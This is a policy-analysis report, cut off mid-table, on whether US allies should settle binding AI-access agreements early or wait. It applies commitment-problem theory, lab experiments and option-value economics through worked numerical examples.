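# Early settlement or waiting: how allies should bargain when an AI power shift is uncertain

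## The ally's choice and the commitment problem behind it

Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Netherlands depend on the United States for much of their security. They also increasingly depend on it for advanced AI, because American companies build most of the strongest models. But they have things the United States wants. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips. Chatham House, a London research institute, says this gives the Netherlands geopolitical leverage. Other governments can offer chips, land and electricity for data centres, or diplomatic support.

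Such a government can trade some of this today for fixed terms, such as guaranteed access to the best American models for the next ten years. Or it can sign nothing binding, keep what it has, and bargain later, when it knows more about how AI will develop. The choice is hard because in ten years the United States may be so far ahead that it no longer needs what the others are selling. If both sides expected to be about as strong then as they are now, this would be an ordinary commercial decision.

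In this report, the *leader* is the state that may pull decisively ahead in AI, usually the United States. An *ally* is a friendly state whose bargaining power would fall if that happened. The ally's *leverage* is what it can obtain in a negotiation because the leader needs something from it or fears losing it, so an ally can lose leverage without becoming poorer. A *power shift* is a change in leverage between two bargainers. A *decisive lead* is an AI advantage large enough for its holder to get its way without others' consent. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter concept, a "decisive strategic advantage" that its holder can also sustain indefinitely, and they doubt that it is technically possible. An ally could lose most of its leverage even if the leader's advantage fell well short of that. *Early settlement* means signing an agreement before the power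 shift to fix the ally's later terms, such as access to models, security guarantees or a share of the gains. *Waiting* means signing nothing binding now and bargaining later.

Both early settlement and waiting have advocates. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips in return for continued access to its best models. It also warns that allies who put off demanding binding limits on American power will have less to bargain with. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* leans the other way, favouring middle powers' freedom to choose and switch suppliers. The question is already practical. Before the July 2026 NATO summit, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Washington was deciding which members could use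 models with strong hacking abilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

### Why a stronger state's promise is hard to believe

A commitment problem exists when a state cannot make a believable promise because it will later have the power and the motive to break it. The theory comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war takes lives and money and some settlement should leave both sides better off. He answered partly that states conceal or exaggerate their strength and resolve. He also argued that commitment problems can lead to war even when neither side hides anything.

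Fearon imagines a rising state that makes a demand in every period, which a declining state can either accept or answer with war. The rising state's chance of winning goes up once, after the first period, and stays up. From then on it will demand as much as the declining state will tolerate without fighting. It cannot credibly promise in the first period to ask for less later, because no court or police force can enforce the promise. The most it can do is give way completely in the first period, while it is still weak. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall far enough relative to the costs of war, it does better to fight at once, even when offered that full concession.

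This commitment problem hurts both sides. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its later strength, and the declining state would like to accept the guarantee. Fearon's historical example is Russia before 1914. Russian leaders might have wished to promise Austria and Germany restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pressed its advantage there anyway, so the promise was hardly worth proposing.

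The declining state in this argument fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not an invasion, so the theory is useful for thinking about allies. Fearon uses the 1991 Gulf War as an illustration. Had Iraq gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard, even though it would not have attacked the United States next. Whatever Saddam Hussein intended, less competition among sellers would have meant higher prices. A well-meaning leader with a decisive lead in AI would be in much the same position as Iraq in this example.

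Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the argument in 2006. His condition for breakdown is:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides could each secure by force, B is the value of everything they have to divide from now on, and δ is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. The left-hand side is how much the rising side's position improves in one period, and the right-hand side is the surplus both sides together save by not fighting. When the shift is bigger than the surplus, no credible promise can keep the peace. Powell works out the case where states are very patient and the rising side's chance of winning increases only once. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, an increase of more than 25 percentage points makes the shift bigger than the surplus.

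### The arithmetic in two periods

The political scientist Branislav Slantchev has a two-period version that is easier to check by hand. Each period has a prize worth 1. The declining side would win a war with probability pH in the first period and pL in the second. War costs the declining side cA and the rising side cB, and the winner keeps the prize for the remaining periods.

If the declining side fights immediately, it can expect 2pH − cA. If it keeps the peace, the most it could possibly get is the whole prize today, worth 1, plus the most that its rival would concede tomorrow to avoid a war, which is pL + cB. Fighting beats even this best possible peace when

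2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

Suppose that pH is 0.7 and that each side's cost of war is 0.1.

| | Chance falls to 0.1 | Chance falls to 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fighting now (2pH − cA) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Best possible peace (1 + pL + cB) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2pH − pL − (cA + cB) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Result | Breakdown | A bargain exists |

With these costs, the line falls at a pL of 0.2. In the right-hand column, the declining side could take 0.9 today and 0.4 tomorrow and do exactly as well as by fighting. But this requires the rising side to be fairly generous in the second period. If the rising side instead offers the least the declining side would accept, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, the declining side gets only 1.2 in total even if it takes the whole prize today, so it fights. "A bargain exists" therefore means that some believable division would work, though the two sides may not reach it.

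A two-period model also overstates the chances of peace. Today's prize is half of all there will ever be to divide, so conceding it can make up for a large shift in power. Over a long future, today's prize is a small share of the total, which is why a much smaller shift is enough to prevent peace in Powell's case.

People in experiments behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), participants played a two-stage game in which the rising side made the offers and its odds of winning improved between the stages. Preventive wars were less common when the shift was smaller or the rising side could commit itself. Communication and repeated play also reduced them, though communication has no role in the basic model. Real bargainers may therefore put some faith in promises that a strictly rational player would ignore. The experiment doesn't show whether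 ministries would do the same with national security at stake.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In a later survey, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell grants that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that a state that sees its position weakening can often offset part of the loss by spending more on arms. He leaves open how often shifting power is the real cause of conflict.

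### Allies cannot lock in their position by fighting

Writers on AI have mostly applied this theory to enemies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, uses Fearon to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Nobody expects allies such as Canada or Japan to start such a war with the United States.

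Powell's mechanism requires that each side be able to use some form of power, at some loss to itself, to lock in a share of the future. In the models above, that power is war, and the winner no longer needs the loser's cooperation. An ally has no comparable option. It can refuse to sell or turn to another supplier, but it can lock in a share only by contract. The leader is still there after signing, and stronger than before, so the ally receives its share later only if the leader still honours the contract.

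The breakdown condition, which predicts war between rivals, therefore means something different between an ally and a leader. When it holds, the leader cannot believably promise the ally anything worth as much as the ally's present position would be if the ally could freeze it, so the ally has to take less.

An agreement's *durability* is the share of its promised protection that survives the power shift. For example, an ally might be able to obtain 0.7 of some benefit today but only 0.1 after the shift. An agreement that promises it 0.7 in both periods is certain to deliver that amount only in the first. If the leader later delivers half of what it promised, the ally receives 0.35, which is 0.25 more than it could then bargain for. If the leader delivers a seventh, the ally receives 0.1, and the agreement adds nothing in the second period.

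Contracts and laws can constrain a stronger successor in some settings. Powell's survey describes American parties that expect to lose control of a state legislature and use their last months in charge to make their policies harder to undo, for instance by giving a friendly governor the power to veto single budget items. In his model, the new majority still changes the terms in its favour, but it changes them less when they are harder to change. These devices work because courts and constitutions remain in place after the election. Powell says the evidence carries over poorly to places with weak institutions, and institutions would be weak between a state with a decisive lead and its allies.

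Patell and Guest explain why the usual penalties for breaking a promise might also weaken. If advanced AI brings enormous growth, a financial penalty that looks huge today may look trivial later. States punish bad faith in later dealings, which a dominant state may not care about. Intentions also change as governments do. Patell and Guest write about American promises to adversaries, and the lesson for allies is mixed. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking faith with an enemy, but voters may well mind more about a broken promise to Britain or Japan. However, an adversary can threaten preventive war, which gives Washington a strong reason to reassure it, and an ally cannot make that threat.

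American policy towards its allies can already change quickly, even without a decisive lead. In September 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models for dangers, could examine them. The White House dropped the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The episode did Britain little harm, but it is a fair example of how the leader can withdraw and restore access without asking the ally.

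One response is to give allies something closer to the military option. Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight later instead of accepting worse terms, its bargaining power would not fall. Forethought's most drastic proposal is meant to supply that missing threat. The United States would accept kill switches that let allies destroy its data centres if it cut off their access to AI. Forethought treats this as a late-stage measure, which makes sense because Washington would have to agree to the switches and then believe that Britain or Japan would use them against their own protector.

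A further complication, which Fearon discusses, is that some concessions are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Chips and data centre sites are somewhat similar, since the leader uses them to build the AI that would make the ally dispensable. Money or a vote at the United Nations does not contribute to the power shift in that way.

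### What the ally does not know

In all of these models, both sides know how far power will shift and in which period. Allied governments don't know this about AI, and they are uncertain about three separate things.

The ally does not know whether a shift will come or how large it would be. In the two-period model, pL might turn out to be 0.1 or 0.3, or it might still be 0.7. The ally also does not know when a shift would come. The model puts the fall between the first and second periods, but a real government cannot tell whether its present leverage will last two years or twenty. Nor does it know whether its leverage would decline over a few months or a decade once the shift began.

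Evidence about one of these may be little help in estimating the others. A government could be quite sure that a large shift is coming but have no idea when. The shift could start late and happen abruptly, or start soon and proceed gradually. Powell's inequality combines size and speed because it measures the change over one period. A fall of 0.6 in a single period therefore enters the inequality as a much larger number than the same fall spread over ten periods.

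## Doubt about how large the shift will be

Branislav Slantchev, who built the two-period model above, remarks that doubt about the size of a shift can favour peace. His model shows how. Suppose again that the declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning now and that war costs each side 0.1. It fights if it is sure that its chance will fall to 0.1, and a bargain exists if it is sure that its chance will fall only to 0.3. Now let it put 40% on the fall to 0.1 and 60% on the fall to 0.3. The average is 0.22, and the left-hand side of the breakdown condition becomes

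2 × 0.7 − 0.22 − 0.2 = 0.98

Breakdown requires more than 1, so the declining side accepts the risk of peace. The best possible peace brings it 1.32 on average, compared with 1.3 from war.

Peace holds here only because the declining side has to choose before it knows how large the shift will be. It may later regret choosing peace. If its chance of winning falls to 0.1, even the most generous peace leaves it with 1.2 in total, and by then it can no longer fight at the old odds.

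Slantchev's point is narrower than it sounds, because the declining side's decision depends only on the average of the possible outcomes. It would behave the same way if it were certain of a fall to 0.22. If the odds change to 60% on a fall to 0.1 and 40% on a fall to 0.3, the average drops to 0.18 and the declining side fights, although it is just as unsure as before. Doubt favours peace when it replaces confidence in the worst outcome, but a government that was confident of a fall to 0.3 becomes more inclined to fight when it learns that 0.1 is possible.

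Gitmez (2017) explains in *Recitation 7*, a set of slides for an MIT course, that Powell's condition also works over longer horizons when the future is uncertain, with the *expected* shift in place of the known one. One example in the slides is closer to an ally's position than war is. It comes from political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, who studied parties that insulate their policies against their opponents even though this makes the policies less efficient. When political uncertainty is low, at least one party does this. A party that is nearly sure to lose power has good reason to pass a clumsy law that its successors cannot easily repeal, while a party with a fair chance of staying in office has less reason to do so. By the same logic, Japan or Canada should accept rigid and expensive terms if it is nearly sure that its leverage will collapse, and should be choosier if it isn't.

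### Estimating a shift from past strength

*Peaceful Uncertainty* (Bas and Schub 2017) drops the assumption, made in most models of commitment problems, that states know which shifts are coming. In its model, each state estimates future shifts from its own and its adversary's past and present capabilities, keeps revising that estimate, and allows for the chance that the estimate is wrong. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states can see the shift coming. Bas and Schub tested the model on historical power shifts and wars between states and found support for it.

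Their result applies most directly to sudden windows of opportunity. In a standard model, a state that has just pulled ahead may know that its advantage will fade, which is a reason to use it at once. A state that has to judge from the record is less sure that the advantage will fade, presumably because the jump that opened the window also raises its estimate of its future strength. Bas and Schub conclude that such windows threaten peace less than earlier theories suggest, and they see applications to nuclear proliferation.

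An allied government should be careful about taking comfort from this. No state has ever held a decisive lead in AI, so a government that estimates the future from past capabilities will give that outcome little weight, whatever its true probability. A low estimate at least keeps rivals from fighting. An ally would not have fought anyway, so the main effect of underestimating the shift is that it asks for too little protection while it can still get some.

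One strand of theory also holds that doubt causes wars. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs on shifts that states bring about deliberately. They argue that economic growth rarely produces a large and rapid shift, and that most such shifts come from military investment. If rivals could see a state's investment decisions perfectly, the state would not start a dangerous programme, because it would know that the programme would provoke an attack. Preventive war therefore requires doubt about what the other side is building.

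I would not read these two results as contradicting each other, because the doubt is about different things.

States in Bas and Schub's model are unsure how capabilities will develop, while those in Debs and Monteiro's are unsure what a rival has chosen to do. A lead in AI involves both kinds of uncertainty. Nobody, including the American companies, knows how much power the next generation of models will confer, but Washington knows more than London or Seoul about what it is building and why. An ally cannot threaten to attack. The closest it can come is to withhold chips or data centre sites, and it can do that in time only if it can see what the leader is doing.

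### What people do when the odds shift

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested Fearon's model in a laboratory in 2009. In each round, one of two anonymous students proposed how to divide a pot worth 1, and the other could accept or force a lottery. The lottery cost each student 0.2, and the winner took the whole pot in that round and every later one. The student receiving the offers had a 0.7 chance of winning the lottery in the first round and only a 0.3 chance afterwards. After each round, a computer ended the game with a probability everyone knew.

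Tingley varied the chance of another round. It was 0.3 for one group of 36 students and 0.7 for another. Fearon's condition for breakdown in this game is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ is the chance of another round, c is the cost of the lottery to the declining player, and p₁ and p₂ are the rising player's chances of winning before and after the shift. When δ is 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.19 and the right-hand side is 0.018, so the declining player should reject any first offer. When δ is 0.3, the condition fails and an offer of about 0.73 should be enough.

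The students moved in the predicted direction only with practice. In their first run through the game, the two groups rejected first-round offers about equally often (54% and 55%). In the second run, the group with the longer expected future rejected 63% and the other group 51%. The gap was wider for generous offers of 0.7 or more, of which the groups rejected 61% and 35%. Some of the offers in that 35% were exactly 0.7, which a player following the theory would also have rejected, but the students' choices were clearly much noisier than the theory predicts.

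Governments rarely get to practise this kind of settlement. Tingley also ran the long-future version with students on a game theory course. Those who had already heard the lecture on repeated games were about 9% more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error included zero effect.

Tingley's experiment tests doubt about the shift only indirectly. The chance of another round is also the chance that the declining player will ever have to bargain from weakness, but lowering it also shortens the time over which a lottery winner collects. Tingley kept the size of the shift fixed and left varying it to later work. Abbink, Dong and Huang varied it in the experiment described earlier and saw fewer preventive wars when the shift was smaller.

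We can still use Fearon's condition to work out how doubt about the size of the shift should affect play in Tingley's game. Suppose the rising player's chance of winning will either stay at 0.3 or jump to 0.7, and nobody knows which until the second round. The condition is linear in p₂, so only the average value of p₂ matters. With a 0.7 chance of another round, the declining player should reject every first offer once the jump is more than about 39% likely. With a 0.3 chance of another round, even a certain jump to complete dominance would not cause a breakdown. A government that is fairly confident of a huge shift may therefore be right not to break off bargaining, if it also thinks the period after the shift matters little.

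The size of a power shift also affects ordinary people's views on foreign policy. In survey experiments for *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley gave respondents short descriptions of an international dispute involving the United States and asked what it should do. When the United States was losing power, larger shifts made respondents more worried that the other side would break its word, and more willing to use force. When it was gaining power, a minority of respondents wanted to exploit the advantage.

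Tingley also varied whether the two countries had publicly committed themselves to the existing division of territory. In the standard theory, these commitments should have had no effect, because making them requires no sacrifice. But they softened the response to large shifts, apparently because many people think countries should act consistently. For an ally, this is modest evidence that a public American promise would keep some force after the balance of power had changed. However, the respondents were members of the public considering territorial disputes, and an administration with a decisive lead in AI would face a far larger temptation to break its promise than any they had to imagine.

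### One promise, three possible futures

The theory so far is about whether two sides fight. An ally has to decide how much to give up today for a promise about the future, and that decision depends on the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. The following example uses invented numbers to show why.

Suppose an ally sees three possible futures. There is a 40% chance of little or no shift, in which case it will later be able to bargain for 0.50 of some benefit, such as access to the best models. There is a 40% chance of a moderate shift, which leaves it with 0.30, and a 20% chance that the leader gains a decisive lead, which leaves the ally with 0.05. Waiting therefore brings the ally 0.33 on average.

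The leader offers an agreement that promises the ally 0.40 whatever happens. The value of that promise depends on what the leader does when it no longer needs the ally. Under a *binding* agreement, the leader always pays in full. Under a *renegotiable* agreement, it can cut the ally's share, but only to 0.25 above what the ally could get with no agreement. Under a *fragile* agreement, it pays in full if the gap between the promise and the ally's new leverage is at most 0.25, and otherwise abandons the agreement.

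| | Little or no shift | Moderate shift | Decisive lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Ally's share with no agreement | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Binding agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Renegotiable agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fragile agreement | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The figure of 0.25 is what the leader would lose by breaking its word, such as its reputation with other allies or a supply of chips. In the renegotiable case, the ally can use that potential loss to bargain for more, because the leader would rather give it 0.30 than give it 0.05 and lose another 0.25. In the fragile case, the leader breaks its word and accepts the loss, and the ally gains nothing from it.

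The binding agreement gives an ally 0.40, the renegotiable one gives 0.38 on average, and the fragile one gives 0.33, the same as waiting. An ally that cares only about averages should therefore give up at most 0.07 for the binding agreement, 0.05 for the renegotiable one, and nothing for the fragile one.

The fragile agreement is worth nothing because its expected gains and losses cancel. It gives the ally an extra 0.10 after a moderate shift but leaves it 0.10 worse off if there is no shift, because the ally has accepted 0.40 when it would otherwise have received 0.50. Both outcomes have a 40% chance. After a decisive shift, the agreement makes no difference. If the moderate shift had a 60% chance and the no-shift outcome only 20%, the same agreement would be worth 0.04.

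Now suppose the ally learns that either AI will change little between the two countries or the leader will pull decisively ahead. The ally puts 62.2% on a later share of 0.50 and 37.8% on 0.05, which leaves the average at 0.33. The binding agreement is still worth 0.07, but the renegotiable agreement falls to 0.03 and the fragile one to −0.06. The leader would have to compensate the ally for signing the fragile agreement, because the ally would be giving up 0.10 in the good outcome for a promise that fails in the bad one.

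This change would have made no difference between enemies in Slantchev's model, because the average is the same. It matters to an ally because the leader's willingness to keep a promise depends on how far the balance has moved, so agreements that can be broken are useful in moderate shifts but fail in decisive ones.

Durability, the share of the promised protection that survives, should therefore be stated for each size of shift rather than as a single number. In the example, every agreement has full durability after a moderate shift. After a decisive shift, the binding agreement keeps all of the promised 0.35 improvement, the renegotiable one keeps about 71% of it, and the fragile one keeps none. With the original odds, an agreement with any durability after a decisive shift is worth something. Once the middle outcome is removed, durability after a decisive shift has to exceed about 47%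 before the ally should give up anything for the agreement. A negotiator who asks only whether the Americans usually keep their promises is likely to misjudge this durability, because the usual cases are moderate shifts.

### Why promises fail after a large shift

Patell and Guest call the weakening of penalties described earlier the *power shift problem*. In the example above, the leader's loss from breaking the agreement was fixed at 0.25. A decisive lead might also reduce that loss, because the leader would no longer need the ally's chips or care much about its own reputation. If the loss fell to 0.10, the renegotiable agreement would be worth 0.02 with the original odds and −0.02 without the middle outcome. A larger shift would therefore both increase the temptation to break the agreement and weaken the penalty for doing so.

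Patell and Guest also show formally why some displays of good faith prove little. A state might spend heavily now to show that it means well, but a state that plans to exploit its lead has even more to gain from looking restrained until the lead arrives, so it will spend the money too. The money is gone whatever the leader does later, so spending it does not affect what the leader will then prefer to do. A penalty imposed only if the leader breaks its promise can change its behaviour, as long as the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise. In the example, that gain is 0.10 after a moderate shift and 0.35 after a decisive one, so a penalty of 0.25 is more than enough for the first but too small for the second.

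This suggests that allies should be somewhat cautious about large gestures. If an American company builds a data centre in Britain as part of an agreement, Britain can't infer much from the construction cost about how the United States will behave in ten years. The data centre helps protect Britain only to the extent that the United States would lose something by breaking the agreement later.

Changes of government, or of a government's aims, create what Patell and Guest call the *type shift problem*. They add that the prospect of dominance may itself make leaders more aggressive, and that nobody in government has experience of power on that scale. In their model, c is an adversary's loss from a preventive war, and V is its loss if a dominant United States exploited its position. Even after a believable promise, the adversary holds back only if the chance that a restrained United States turns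 aggressive is no greater than c/V. If war would be a tenth as bad as being exploited, the adversary won't hold back when that chance is above 10%.

An ally has no option of preventive war to weigh against the agreement, so its threshold depends on what it must give up to get the agreement. Suppose that the leader would honour the promise of 0.40 after a decisive shift if its present government were still in power, but would abandon it under a hostile successor. Without the middle outcome, an agreement that requires no concession is worth signing if the chance of a hostile successor is below about 53%. If the ally has to give up 0.03, the limit falls to about 30%. In this example, an ally can therefore tolerate much more doubt about American intentions than an adversary can, as long as it gives up little. The danger for the ally is making a valuable, irreversible concession in exchange for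 a promise that only a friendly administration would keep.

### When the decisive lead is itself doubtful

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about promises when a decisive lead is uncertain. An adversary may doubt that AI can produce such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. Each doubt means Washington has to provide less reassurance. It needs only to bring the perceived danger below the point at which preventive war looks worthwhile, rather than prove that it would be restrained in every future.

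A hypothetical example shows how much this doubt can help. Suppose an adversary would go to war if it saw more than a 20% chance of being exploited. If it is certain the United States will gain a decisive lead, and thinks there is a 50% chance Washington would abuse it, American promises have to reduce that 50% to 20% to prevent war. If it thinks there is only a 25% chance of a decisive lead, its chance of being exploited is 12.5%, and it has no reason to attack even without a promise.

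The same reasoning helps an ally less. The adversary has a yes-or-no decision, so danger below its threshold does not affect what it does. An ally is deciding how much to give up for an agreement, and every change in the odds affects that amount. If the chance of a decisive lead is 20%, the difference between a binding agreement and a fragile one is worth 0.07 to the ally. At 2% it would be worth less than 0.01, and the ally could reasonably sign a fragile agreement without worrying much about the decisive case. The leader's promise would be easier to believe, but the ally would also have less need of it.

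Allies should also be wary of fully adopting Patell and Guest's scepticism, because an ally could lose its leverage through a shift much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage. If American laboratories found a way to make advanced chips without ASML's machines, Dutch leverage could fall to about 0.05 while Russian and Chinese missiles deterred as effectively as before. A government could therefore think a decisive strategic advantage is close to impossible and still put a 20% chance on the worst outcome in the example.

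The possibility of a temporary lead is more encouraging. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary who expects to catch up needs American restraint to last only until the strategic situation changes. Similarly, a leading country that expects to need allies such as Japan or South Korea again in five years has a reason to treat them decently until then, but that reason disappears if the country expects to stay ahead permanently.

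### Insurance for a cautious ally

The calculations so far assume that the ally cares only about its average share. Most governments would probably be more cautious about things they cannot do without. A common way to represent this caution is to measure the ally's welfare by the logarithm of its share. Every halving of the share is then equally bad, whether from 0.50 to 0.25 or from 0.10 to 0.05.

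An ally with these preferences would accept a guaranteed 0.26 instead of the original gamble, even though the gamble averages 0.33. Without the middle outcome, it would accept 0.21. The binding agreement still delivers 0.40, so its advantage over the gamble rises from 0.14 to 0.19. For this ally, the agreement serves as insurance, which is more valuable when the possible outcomes are more spread out.

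The next table compares an ally that looks only at averages with a cautious one. For the cautious ally, the value of an agreement is the increase in the guaranteed share that it considers equally good. The last row shows a fragile agreement that promises 0.30 instead of 0.40.

| | Averages only, original odds | Averages only, no middle outcome | Cautious, original odds | Cautious, no middle outcome |
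| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding, promises 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Renegotiable, promises 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Fragile, promises 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fragile, promises 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Caution greatly increases the value of the renegotiable agreement, which still yields 0.30 in the worst outcome. It adds almost nothing to the value of the fragile agreement, which promises 0.40 but fails in that outcome. The table therefore suggests that worry about AI is a poor reason for a government to sign a fragile agreement.

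The smaller promise does better because the leader never has a good enough reason to break it. Even after a decisive shift, the promised 0.30 exceeds the ally's leverage of 0.05 by only 0.25. An ally that cares about its average outcome should refuse the smaller promise, since it would give up 0.20 in the best outcome, but a cautious ally should prefer it to the more generous one. This is a reason to ask for less than the leader would sign, at least until better contract terms can make a larger promise hold.

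The results for a cautious ally depend heavily on the guess about the worst outcome. If the ally's share after a decisive shift were 0.01 instead of 0.05, its average share with the original odds would fall only from 0.33 to 0.32. But a cautious ally would accept a guaranteed share as low as 0.19 in place of the gamble, down from 0.26. Nobody can estimate the worst-case share that finely, so for a cautious ally, the ranking of the agreements is more reliable than the exact figures.

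It is also uncertain how cautious governments are. In discussing why people might react strongly to decline, Tingley draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. That would make an ally keen to protect what it has. But the theory also holds that people often gamble when every option looks like a loss. A minister who compares a promise of 0.30 with the 0.50 the country could still get if no shift came may see the promise as a loss and prefer to wait.

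The same government may also have good reason to be cautious about some things but not others. If Britain's share of the profits from AI turned out to be half what it had hoped, it could adjust its budget. Losing the models that its hospitals or cyber defences rely on would be much harder to cope with, so it makes sense to accept a smaller but more reliable promise of access to those models and take more risk over the money.

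## Doubt about when the shift will come, and the value of waiting

In the calculations so far, the ally had one chance to sign. In practice, Britain or Japan can usually turn down an agreement this year and ask for one next year, when it knows more. *Option value* is the gain from being able to decide later, with more information. Economists learned to measure it by studying land and factories, where someone must decide whether to take an irreversible step when its outcome is uncertain.

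### What it is worth to decide later

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, who showed that doubt about an activity's environmental costs can itself be a reason to restrict it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with a tract of land that a planner can develop now, develop later or leave alone. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner finds out whether the land is worth more developed or wild. A planner who has left it alone can then take the better of the two, so the land's expected value in the second period is

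E[max(value developed, value preserved)]

A planner who ignores the coming information commits today to whichever looks better on average, and gets only

max(E[value developed], E[value preserved])

The first quantity is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value. Suppose development will turn out to be worth either 10 more than preservation or 10 less, with equal odds. Their expected values are the same today, so choosing now gains nothing on average. A planner who waits to find out will develop the land only if development is worth more, for an average gain of 5.

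In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck apply similar reasoning to companies. Fisher proves that their option value is formally the same quantity as the environmental one. He also points out that being able to postpone a decision is valuable only if the person deciding learns something in the meantime.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10%. Building the factory now is worth $300 on average, so under the usual business-school rule the company would build it. But waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The company should therefore wait, and the option to do so is worth the $86 difference.

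If the good price is $200 instead of $150, both plans gain $250 and the gap between them stays at $86. If the bad price is $25 instead of $50, building now loses another $125, while the value of waiting does not change. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, traces this asymmetry to Bernanke's 1983 article on investment. Worse potential bad news makes a company less willing to invest today, but better potential good news does not make it more willing, because a company that waits can still build when the good news arrives.

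*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), an earlier version of the article, gives a convenient rule, which is to commit now if the cost of delay is greater than the chance that the next news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the average size of that mistake. In one of the paper's examples, an energy cartel might collapse at any time, so investors don't know whether to build machines that use energy or machines that save it. Investment can stop even though building either kind looks better than keeping the money.

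Bernanke adds that uncertainty has no effect on the decision if it will not shrink soon. Allied governments could easily overlook this. Not knowing when AI will transform the balance of power is a reason to wait only if someone will know more next year.

Competition also leaves less time to wait. Pindyck notes that a company may have to invest quickly to keep a rival out, and that irreversibility matters less when there is less time to delay. But the fear that someone else will move first does not always end the waiting. In *The Risk of War* (Gauthier 2024), one country may seize a shared resource whose value fluctuates, and another may go to war over it. War may never come, even though both countries are inclined to pre-empt.

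### The ally has two things it cannot get back

The owner of the factory can lose only the money spent on it, but an ally can lose in two ways. First, it may be unable to take back its concessions. Chips sent to American data centres will already have trained American models, and a national laboratory closed in return for access to those models may be impossible to rebuild. Second, it may be unable to recover its leverage. Once American companies could do without ASML's machines, the Netherlands couldn't make itself necessary again by refusing to sell them.

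Environmental policy has the same structure, as Pindyck explains in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the draft of an article published in 2000. A coal-burning power company cannot recover what it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason for the government to wait before requiring the equipment. But pollution builds up and fades slowly, so cutting emissions early has what Pindyck calls a "sunk benefit", which is a reason to hurry. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis takes neither reason into account.

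In Pindyck's main example, a government certain about future damage should act once each ton of accumulated pollution does $16 of harm a year. If the estimate of the harm fluctuates by about 20% a year, the government should wait until the harm reaches $32, and if it fluctuates by 40%, until about $60. The harm is currently $20, so the government should act now if it is certain, but wait at either level of uncertainty. *A remark on R.S. Pindyck* later found an error in another part of the article but confirmed the linear case, which these figures use.

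*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2001) gives a simpler version that is closer to the ally's choice. A government can adopt a $2 billion policy now or decide in ten years, when it will know whether the annual harm is $10 or $30 a ton. Waiting saves it an expected $1.330 billion and causes $1.243 billion of extra damage, so waiting is slightly better. These figures assume that 2% of the pollution disappears each year. If only 1% does, the extra damage rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act now.

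An ally's equivalent of that 2% is how readily it can regain lost leverage. An ally that expects the leader's advantage to fade can wait longer than one that expects it to be permanent.

Pindyck also widens the range of possible harm to $0 or $40 a ton, which leaves the average at $20. The case for waiting becomes much stronger, and it remains strong even if the pollution fades at the slower rate. The worse worst case doesn't weaken it, because a government that waited adopts the policy anyway in that outcome. The benefit of waiting comes from the other outcome, in which the pollution does no harm and the government has saved the money.

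An early agreement is also a mistake if the shift never comes, because the ally will have given up chips or diplomatic support for protection it didn't need.

The pollution case differs from the ally's in an important way. The government in Pindyck's example can always adopt its policy in the tenth year at the same cost, whereas an ally that waits may find that the leader demands more or no longer wants what the ally offers.

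### When to settle and when to wait

*Warning time* is the time between clear evidence that a decisive lead is coming and the loss of the ally's leverage. An ally can safely wait if there will be enough warning time to negotiate. The calculation below uses invented values for six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Chance that the leader gains a decisive lead in the period the ally is planning for | 0.3 |
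| L | Ally's loss from that lead if it has no agreement | 100 |
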